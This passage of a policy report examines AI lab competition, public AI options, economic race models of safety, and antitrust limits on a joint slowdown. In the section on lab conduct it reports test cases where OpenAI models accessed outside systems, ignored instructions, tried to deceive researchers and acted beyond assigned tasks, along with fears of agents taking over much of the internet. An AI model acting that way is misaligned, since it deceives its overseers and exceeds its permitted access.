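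Public buyers can affect competition among chip makers too. The designers of Dawn, a British public supercomputer at Cambridge, chose Intel's chips partly to avoid depending on Nvidia's proprietary software.

### Public models

Switzerland's Apertus is a rare example of a large model built entirely by public institutions. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published its parameters, training data and methods. Companies that release open-weight models seldom publish all three. The larger version took about 6 million GPU-hours to train, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. It performed about as well as other fully open models but far worse than frontier models.

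Public models are most useful where private labs see little profit, and they can be worth having there without beating Claude or ChatGPT. The United Arab Emirates developed Falcon partly for Arabic speakers, and India plans models for languages that companies are unlikely to support. The US government's AuroraGPT is a research assistant for scientists.

### Public shares in private labs

A government can also buy part of a private company. Chinese governments provide venture capital to AI start-ups and own stakes in some of them. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, without a board seat.

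If a government bought shares in a lab, taxpayers would benefit from the lab's profits, but customers would not gain another supplier. Ownership could also make the government less willing to restrain prices. Suppose it owns 10 percent of a lab that raises its prices and earns another $1 billion a year. The government gains $100 million, while customers pay at least $1 billion more. Voting shares could help a government influence safety decisions, but it could make the same demands by law without buying shares. At Anthropic's June 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 10 percent stake would cost $96.5 billion, about 37 times what NAIRR's task force requested.

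### What the budgets could buy

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day. The table shows how long each public budget would last at that rate.

| Programme | Public budget | Equivalent Anthropic spending |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus | More than 20 million francs, plus supercomputer time | About 6 hours |
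| NAIRR operations centre, over five years | $35m | 8 hours |
| NSF regional hubs | $100m | 22 hours |
| First stage of the UK's research computers | £500m | 6 days |
| Seven US supercomputers (requested) | $1.2bn | 11 days |
| NAIRR as first proposed, over six years | $2.6bn | 24 days |
| EU gigafactories, including private money | €20bn | 7 months |

The comparison slightly understates NAIRR's resources, because the $35 million pays for staff and coordination, not the donated computing power. Even so, of the programs in the table, only the European fund would pay for a month of frontier AI development.

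Competing with the best models would cost much more than any government has proposed spending. Anthropic spent at least $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of at least $13 billion. That is more than three times the president's total budget request for NSF, and a public lab would also need chips to serve its customers.

A model that trails the frontier is a more realistic goal. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, and followers can skip many failed experiments. The $2.6 billion the task force requested is $433 million a year, which might be enough for a respectable model, although training runs have since become more expensive.

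Open-weight models already offer customers something similar to a public option, yet they account for only about 4 percent of enterprise spending. A public model of the same quality would probably do no better. It would hold down prices for routine work, where competition is already strong, but not for the difficult tasks that bring in most of the leading labs' revenue.

A public model would matter more if private open-weight developers ran out of funding or stopped publishing their models. It could then preserve a cheap alternative, but only if the public lab already had experienced staff. A government could not build a good lab in the months before the existing models became obsolete.

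Supporting research is much cheaper. A university group studying how models fail may need a few hundred GPUs for a month, and NAIRR's 800 projects show demand. For countries that cannot afford a lab of their own, Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends buying from several suppliers and requiring that systems and data can move between them.

### Arguments for a public lab

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), argue that the United States should not depend on a few dominant companies for technology it needs for defence. They want the government to build data centres, train models on them and hire its own AI experts. They emphasise hiring because agencies that contract out technical work can lose the knowledge they need to judge what they buy, and they cite the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website in 2013 as an example. This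 argument holds even if a public lab never lowers private prices, because officials who have trained a model would be better at buying and regulating models.

The Public AI Network (2024), a group that promotes public infrastructure for AI, calls in its white paper *Public AI* for permanently funded, publicly controlled services that are available to everyone free or at cost. The paper argues that a reliable public provider would "guarantee the big players play fairly", because customers could always leave. For that to work, the public service would have to be nearly as good as the private ones, as the example of the two agents showed.

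The Public AI Network also expects public developers to set safety standards that private labs could adopt or governments could require. A public lab would have less commercial pressure to release a model early. But Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI partly to keep the United States ahead of China, and a lab with that mission could rush releases as much as a private one.

### Talent, chips and politics

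Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public lab would achieve much. Private investors are already investing heavily in AI, including in new companies, so a lack of capital does not keep competitors out. Labs instead compete for a limited number of researchers and chips, and Meta reportedly offered some engineers pay packages of $100 million. A government would struggle to reach the frontier without matching such offers, and if it did match them, it might mostly take people and chips away from private labs.

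This is a strong argument against a public competitor at the frontier, but a weaker one against public research computing, which serves people the market neglects. Goldstein and Salib would themselves support a state project with a goal private companies were unlikely to pursue.

Political support for public AI is also unreliable. After the 2024 election, Britain's new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and then promised £750 million for the Edinburgh machine the following year. A model falls far behind after a year without research. TVA has largely avoided this problem since 1959 by paying for its power system from its own sales, but a public lab could do that only if customers wanted its product.

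A government that owns an AI lab could also press it to make its model favour official views or to hand over users' conversations. Publishing the model and its training data, as the Swiss did, would make bias easier to detect, and letting people run the model on their own computers would keep their conversations from the government.

A crash in AI investment would weaken Goldstein and Salib's objections by making chips and researchers easier to get. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. TVA also began in a depression, when private companies were building little. But the chips in those data centres would last only a few years, so the government would have to keep buying new ones even after acquiring the buildings cheaply.

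## Are labs safer with fewer competitors?

Most economic models of AI races predict that labs take more risks when they have more competitors. These models leave out much of what could make a lab without competitors dangerous, such as weak outside scrutiny and customers who cannot leave. Studies of nuclear power and banking do not show that competition generally makes companies careless. The remedies affect safety mainly by changing how much a lab gains from being first and how easily it can refuse a dangerous customer.

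### A race that trades safety for speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c – s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 – s.

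A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 – e, where e measures hostility between teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain equals the cost when

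s = µ / (e × n)

or teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers safety because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by being careless.

The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2, so that the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
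| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the hostility would cut the 60 percent to 20 percent. Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams that know they are weak gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. In one case, more teams make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams gamble and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak.

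Frontier labs are closest to the bottom row, since they publish test results and customers compare their models within days. But nobody has measured µ or e for AI, so the percentages are only illustrative. The model also assumes a finish line, but according to an article in Lawfare, AI competition has none, and knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI expect to keep taking the lead from each other, coming second in one round hurts each of them less than the model assumes.

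### What newer models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the firms favour speed more. Giving each firm more money always brings powerful AI sooner, but it lowers the risk of disaster only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, more money raises the risk, and firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a rival's disaster would hurt them just as much.

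Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar race. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab ruins them all. A lab with N – 1 rivals accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard, roughly the chance of disaster, by at least

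N × r + κ × (N – 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth. With three labs this comes to 8.3 percentage points. With one lab the second term disappears and 0.25 points is enough, the same as under a rule that binds every lab.

| Number of labs | Share of compute spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
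|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The dangerous period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that three labs would spend half their compute on capability. The table therefore shows how risk changes with the number of labs, but is weak evidence of how high the risk is. With a starting figure of 25 percent instead, a common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 percent. If each lab brings its own hazard, risk also rises with every added lab, up to five.

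A monopolist would still take risks. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing at any time, and shows that they always go at least as far as a monopolist would. Suppose another step has a 2 percent chance of ending all profits, but would otherwise raise a monopolist's profits by 1 percent and those of a firm with a close rival by 3 percent. The monopolist stops and the competing firm continues, so knowing how strong a rival is can make a race worse. The two firms stop at a definite point if each sees at once when the other stops, but they may never stop if that information is delayed long enough.

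Competition can delay AI as well as rush it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms release too early when being first pays well, especially if their technologies are alike. Under other conditions, each firm waits for a rival to try the technology first, and too few enter.

### The case against a single lab

A lab that fears ruin has a reason to be careful, but it considers only its own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many of the harms from AI fall on people who are neither owners nor customers. It also predicts that competition will penalize firms that delay releases for testing. Removing competitors would end that penalty, but only law or public pressure can make a lab account for the harm it does to others.

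A monopolist may be harder to regulate. In a theoretical model by the economists Gratton and Lee, a firm's power to avoid regulation matches the standard measures of its market power, whether the government regulates through bans, taxes or technical agencies. Gratton and Lee recommend independent oversight of industry standards and rules that a bare majority cannot undo.

Competing labs also scrutinize each other. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with simulated misuse more readily than Claude did. Only another lab with similar skills could have run such tests so easily. Customers who dislike the results can move their spending to another lab, and many already pay more than one.

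In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) consider the extreme case, where Western governments merge all work on human-level AI. A merger would end racing among Western labs. Its effect on China is unclear, because a longer American lead might make a race pointless or might push China to go faster. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power, leaving whoever controlled the only powerful AI with no equal to check them. They call the essay a rough research note and suggest working to improve both arrangements before choosing one.

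Fewer labs are better for security. If each lab has an independent 10 percent chance a year of having its best model stolen, the chance that at least one of three labs does is 27 percent (1 – 0.9³). A single lab would be safer unless being the only target raised its own risk above 27 percent. Similarly, a dangerous customer who can try several labs in turn is more likely to find one that fails to recognise the danger.

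### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Nuclear power is a test of whether the pursuit of profit makes companies careless with a dangerous technology. About half of US commercial reactors went from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers expected the new owners to neglect safety.

Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that utilities kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012) estimated the increase in output at about 10 percent, mostly from shorter shutdowns.

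When a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at a market price of $40 a megawatt-hour stops, its owner loses $960,000 a day in revenue, whereas a regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power. Well-maintained reactors stop less often, so the owner's interest partly matched the public's.

This evidence applies only partly to AI. Labs also lose money when their service fails or an agent destroys a customer's files, so competition should encourage them to prevent such failures. It gives them less reason to prevent harms that customers do not notice, such as a model helping a stranger plan an attack. Reactor owners were not racing to build a new kind of reactor, and the same federal safety agency inspected every plant before and after the sales. The sales also concentrated ownership. By the time of Davis and Wolfram's study, three companies controlled a third of nuclear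 capacity, so some of the improvement may have come from larger, more experienced operators.

### The dispute over banks

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks fail. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) attributes part of the wave of American bank failures in the 1980s to competition. A bank with market power expects years of good profits, which it would lose by failing. For example, a risky loan might earn a bank an extra $5 million but carry a 5 percent chance of ruin. If the bank's future profits are worth $200 million, the expected loss from making the loan is $10 million, so the bank refuses. If competition has reduced those profits to $50 million, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and the bank accepts. Keeley found that large banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured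 deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that Keeley's argument leaves out how borrowers respond to interest rates. Suppose a business borrows $100. A safe project returns $120 for certain, and a risky one returns $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5 percent interest, the business keeps $15 from the safe project and $12.50 on average from the risky one. At 12 percent, it keeps $8 from the safe project and $9 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one. A bank that uses its market power to charge more can therefore end up with riskier loans.

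*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss, 2009) studied 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries. It found that banks with more market power had riskier loans, but also more capital and less overall exposure to risk.

Keeley's argument fits AI labs fairly well. A company worth close to a trillion dollars, as Anthropic was in June 2026, has much more to lose from a scandal than a start-up that is running out of money. This favours a few profitable labs over many struggling ones, but it does not require a monopoly. The argument works only for disasters that would ruin the lab. Deposit insurance weakened it for banks by making others pay for failure, and most victims of a serious AI accident would likewise be outsiders.

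Boyd and De Nicoló's argument has a looser parallel among AI labs. If a careful lab charges high prices, some customers will move to cheaper open-weight models, which they can run without the lab's safeguards.

### What labs have done while competing

Early signs from 2025 supported the race models. In April, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In July, though, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, then released it 25 days later.

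OpenAI's delays in 2026 were more serious. During internal cybersecurity tests, an unreleased model accessed outside systems. In August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also gave early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the highest cyber risk level in its policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing power.

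OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but then cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October, but OpenAI confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In testing, it had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now requires evidence-based safety arguments before such work continues, and acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

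These decisions came when OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution. They show that a lab in a tight race can still hold back a model. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), but any harm is hard to see so far. OpenAI's share of Ramp's business customers rose slightly between August and October, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Eleven days is also short compared with the six months by which open-weight models trail the leaders.

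GPT-6.1 Astra's faults may have made it a bad product as well as a dangerous one, since businesses do not want agents that deceive them. A better test would be a case where a lab withheld a model its customers wanted because the model endangered other people. Anthropic's staged release of Mythos comes closest, because ordinary customers had to wait.

In Gan's model, one lab's caution achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would follow a credible promise to slow down. Competition law affects whether labs could make such promises to one another.

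### How each remedy would change safety

| Remedy | Number of labs racing | Money for safety | Refusing dangerous customers | Places holding powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Similar, or fewer if young labs lose funding | Probably less | Harder for clouds that must serve every lab | Similar |
| Interoperability | More assistants, but few new frontier labs | Slightly less if margins fall | Harder without safety checks | Similar, unless labs must publish models |
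| Equal access | Similar | Slightly less | Harder without a clear exception | Similar |
| Price regulation | Fewer if it comes with licences to enter | Depends on what the regulator allows | Depends on any duty to serve | Fewer if fewer labs enter |
| Public option | One more if a public lab aims for the frontier | More, if the budget covers it | Impossible once a model is public | At least one more |

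Separating Google's cloud from Gemini would probably not change the number of labs, but Gemini's owner would pay more for compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, simulated firms that split their spending between safety and performance. Among similar firms, higher compute prices improved safety only if extra spending raised performance faster than it raised safety. Whether that holds for current labs is unknown, so it would be unwise to count on higher compute prices to slow a race. A cloud company without its own lab might be better placed to inspect large training runs, because labs would have less reason to suspect it of spying for a competitor. If the company were required to serve every lab on the same terms, it would still need permission to cut off a lab that failed the inspection.

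Interoperability could either raise or lower the reward for being first. In Gan's model, halving κ, the value of a head start, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 percent. If customers can switch easily, an early lead is worth less in the long run, but a lab that takes the lead also gains customers faster. Labs now earn much of their money from short leads, so easier switching might at first make them hurry more.

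Forcing labs to publish their work would have a larger effect. In Gan's model, if all labs shared their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. Publishing the AI models themselves would be riskier, because anyone could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall the copies. Letting users export a chatbot's memory doesn't carry these risks.

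Equal-access rules would leave the race between labs mostly unchanged. Their main danger is that, without a clear safety exception, a lab might serve a careless customer to avoid a lawsuit. Even with that exception, a customer that one lab turns away can try the others unless the labs share a standard.

Price regulation would shrink the prize. In Gan's model, if the prize were a quarter of the industry's eventual value instead of half, labs would spend 8 percent of their compute on capability and the risk would fall to 49 percent. But if a lab's allowed profit depended on its capital, the lab could prefer buying chips to hiring safety researchers, and chips can also speed up capability research. The reactors Hausman studied became safer after price regulation ended, which is another reason to doubt that such regulation would make labs safer. A regulator could instead pay for safety staff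 on better terms than for chips, if it could tell useful safety work from the rest.

Models differ on whether adding a public lab would make AI development safer. Armstrong and colleagues would expect another team to add risk in most cases, and they recommend merging teams. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can help, by offering a safer route to powerful AI and encouraging private labs to be more careful (UChicago Harris, 2026). Both results can hold if the public lab does not race, but a government that wanted to beat China might push it to.

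Subsidising a private lab instead could also backfire. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one firm could make disaster very unlikely, but that subsidising a firm only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduced safety. Paying for outside researchers' compute avoids this problem because it adds no competitor at the frontier. It also gives people with no stake in any lab the means to test the labs' models.

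## Can competing labs agree to slow down without forming a cartel?

A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to limit competition, usually by fixing prices or holding back supply. Under US law, AI labs can probably test each other's models, set technical standards and share warnings about threats. An agreement to train or release models more slowly could count as a cartel, even if the labs wanted to prevent accidents. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a waiver, and subscribers sued four labs within a week. A law requiring every lab to slow down would solve the legal problem, but it could protect the leading labs from newer ones.

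### What rivals may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

Labs could break these rules with good intentions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of two labs that agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford safety research. Two labs might also agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. A court would probably condemn both agreements outright.

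Felstead expects most joint safety work to survive an antitrust challenge, including tests like those OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. The legal risk grows when labs exchange commercial secrets during this work. A lab that tests a competitor's unreleased model may learn its capabilities and release date.

A 1993 law already protects some kinds of cooperation. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and to bodies that set standards. If the participants notify the government, anyone who sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products, so it probably would not cover a joint pause.

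A 2015 cybersecurity law went further and exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a similar exemption for AI labs in July 2026. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Banks–Schiff bill, as Mills describes it, would let labs warn one another about an attack but not delay their models together.

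### Why a joint pause is the hard case

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that labs test their models for dangerous abilities and pause work on any that fail. Other labs would also pause work on similar models until the developer had investigated the failure and added safeguards. Felstead compares four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What the labs do | Risk under US antitrust law |
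|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause if any member's model fails | High, because a court could condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any lab | Lower, but one lab's failure still stops the others' work |
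| Legal requirement | Labs obey a law that tells them when to pause | None |

A pause needs clear promises, inspections and penalties, or labs will suspect one another of cheating. The same features help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists, as Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

Safety may not be a good defence either. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers. But a lab's lawyers would be reluctant to spend years in court testing that argument.

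The courts have good economic reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. Labs spend heavily on research largely because their rivals do, so they could all profit from an agreement to spend less, even if they cared nothing about safety. If every leading lab had used a quarter less compute for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have saved about $1.6 billion, or 10 percent of its revenue, without losing ground to the others.

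### The September proposals

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading labs did so in a way it could verify. Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

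He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. For the second, Amodei wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

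Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei that day. Altman also promised to give evaluators the same access. Two days later, he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

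European law offers no equivalent waiver. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that it informally protects standards agreed between competitors only when they concern sustainability. The leading labs also sell in Europe, so a US waiver would solve only part of their problem.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

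On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the labs' safety concerns are fake.

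To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit accusing the Baby Bells of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, because the plaintiffs had shown only that the companies behaved alike. Public statements that slower progress would be good are similarly weak evidence of a promise to delay. Lehane's confirmation that the labs were already working together is more useful to the plaintiffs, but the labs could have spent those weeks on lawful standards.

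According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. US law generally allows this even when companies want rules that would hurt their competitors. In 1961 the Supreme Court let railways campaign together for laws against truckers. Antitrust law can therefore punish labs for agreeing among themselves to slow down, but it does little to stop them lobbying for a government-imposed slowdown that favours them.

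### From a waiver to legislation

The labs' request met resistance in Washington. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, which went well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described.

In November, Amodei turned to legislation, proposing a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own development, and slow the most advanced work more generally. He still rejected a complete halt as unworkable and undesirable.

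On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

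Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(–1/n)

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other labs, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its text prediction.

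The choice of measure affects competition as well as safety. A limit on perplexity would constrain a lab that relies on text prediction before it constrained one that relies on reinforcement learning, even if their products were equally capable. Labs that choose the measure together could therefore pick one that holds back a competitor. Felstead thinks the labs would have a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason if an independent auditor applied an objective test.

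### Do labs need an exemption?

The labs argue that none of them can slow down alone. Anthropic warned in a June essay that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to decide what to do. Slowing down alone is also a serious commercial risk, since Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on AI-assisted research. But OpenAI paused its training in September and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra without an agreement. Labs can evidently manage short delays alone, so the argument is much stronger for a slowdown that lasts many months.

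Critics think the labs are asking for more than they need. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Hanley works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law gives labs more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests.

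Labs have little current guidance on this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several people had asked them to address AI safety. Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough, because their main safe harbour covered companies with a combined share of at most 20 percent of a market, far less than Anthropic and OpenAI have. A separate safe harbour for research required at least three comparable independent research efforts outside the group, which would be hard to find if all the leading labs joined.

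Labs can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may say that it would, say that it does not intend to, or decline to answer. A favourable reply reflects only the department's present intentions, and neither a reply nor new guidelines would stop customers or state governments from suing. Private subscribers brought the *Buist* case, so guidance alone would not have prevented it.

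Guidance is probably enough for joint testing, standards and threat warnings, which courts are already likely to accept. A joint slowdown needs an act of Congress. Even the waiver Amodei requested would not be enough if it covered only conversations, because the labs could still be sued for adopting a limit they had discussed.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that racing for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, goes further and compares strict safety rules to an approval process, designed by drug companies, that keeps out generic drugs.

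A slowdown's effect on competition depends partly on the kind of limit. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. If a rule stops the leader at its current level, the follower catches up in six months. If a rule instead halves everyone's speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level, so the leader can charge high prices for each new model for longer.

Altman and Brockman's proposal resembles a ceiling that rises as labs prove their safeguards, whereas Amodei's September plan included limits on the rate of progress. A ceiling is better for competition than a rate limit, provided followers can keep working below it. Its weakness on safety is that foreign labs outside the agreement could pass it.

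The cost of proving that a model is safe could also favour large labs. If the tests and paperwork for one model cost $200 million, that would be about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but nearly four times MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025. Amodei has asked for the government to be able to block models that fail safety tests. This could be hardest on open-weight developers, since users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Customers would lose a cheap alternative if the rule covered models well behind the frontier.

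Lawmakers could reduce these risks by applying the limits only to models at or near the frontier, so a small lab could grow without a costly approval. They could pay for new entrants' tests and give those firms a say in writing the standards. A ban on discussing prices, customers and release plans would make it harder for the labs to turn safety meetings into ordinary collusion.

Government supervision is necessary but has a poor record on its own. Regulators oversaw AT&T's purchases of its competitors after 1921 and approved nearly all of them. Without their own technical staff, the officials supervising a slowdown would depend on the leading labs to tell them which limits were reasonable. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help because Anthropic's version lets them publish what they find.

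One model for supervision is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Each agreement expires after five years unless renewed, which is far too long for AI, where the leading lab changed within a year. A slowdown agreement should probably expire after six to twelve months. To renew it, the labs should have to show, using evidence from evaluators they do not control, that they spent the time making their models safer.
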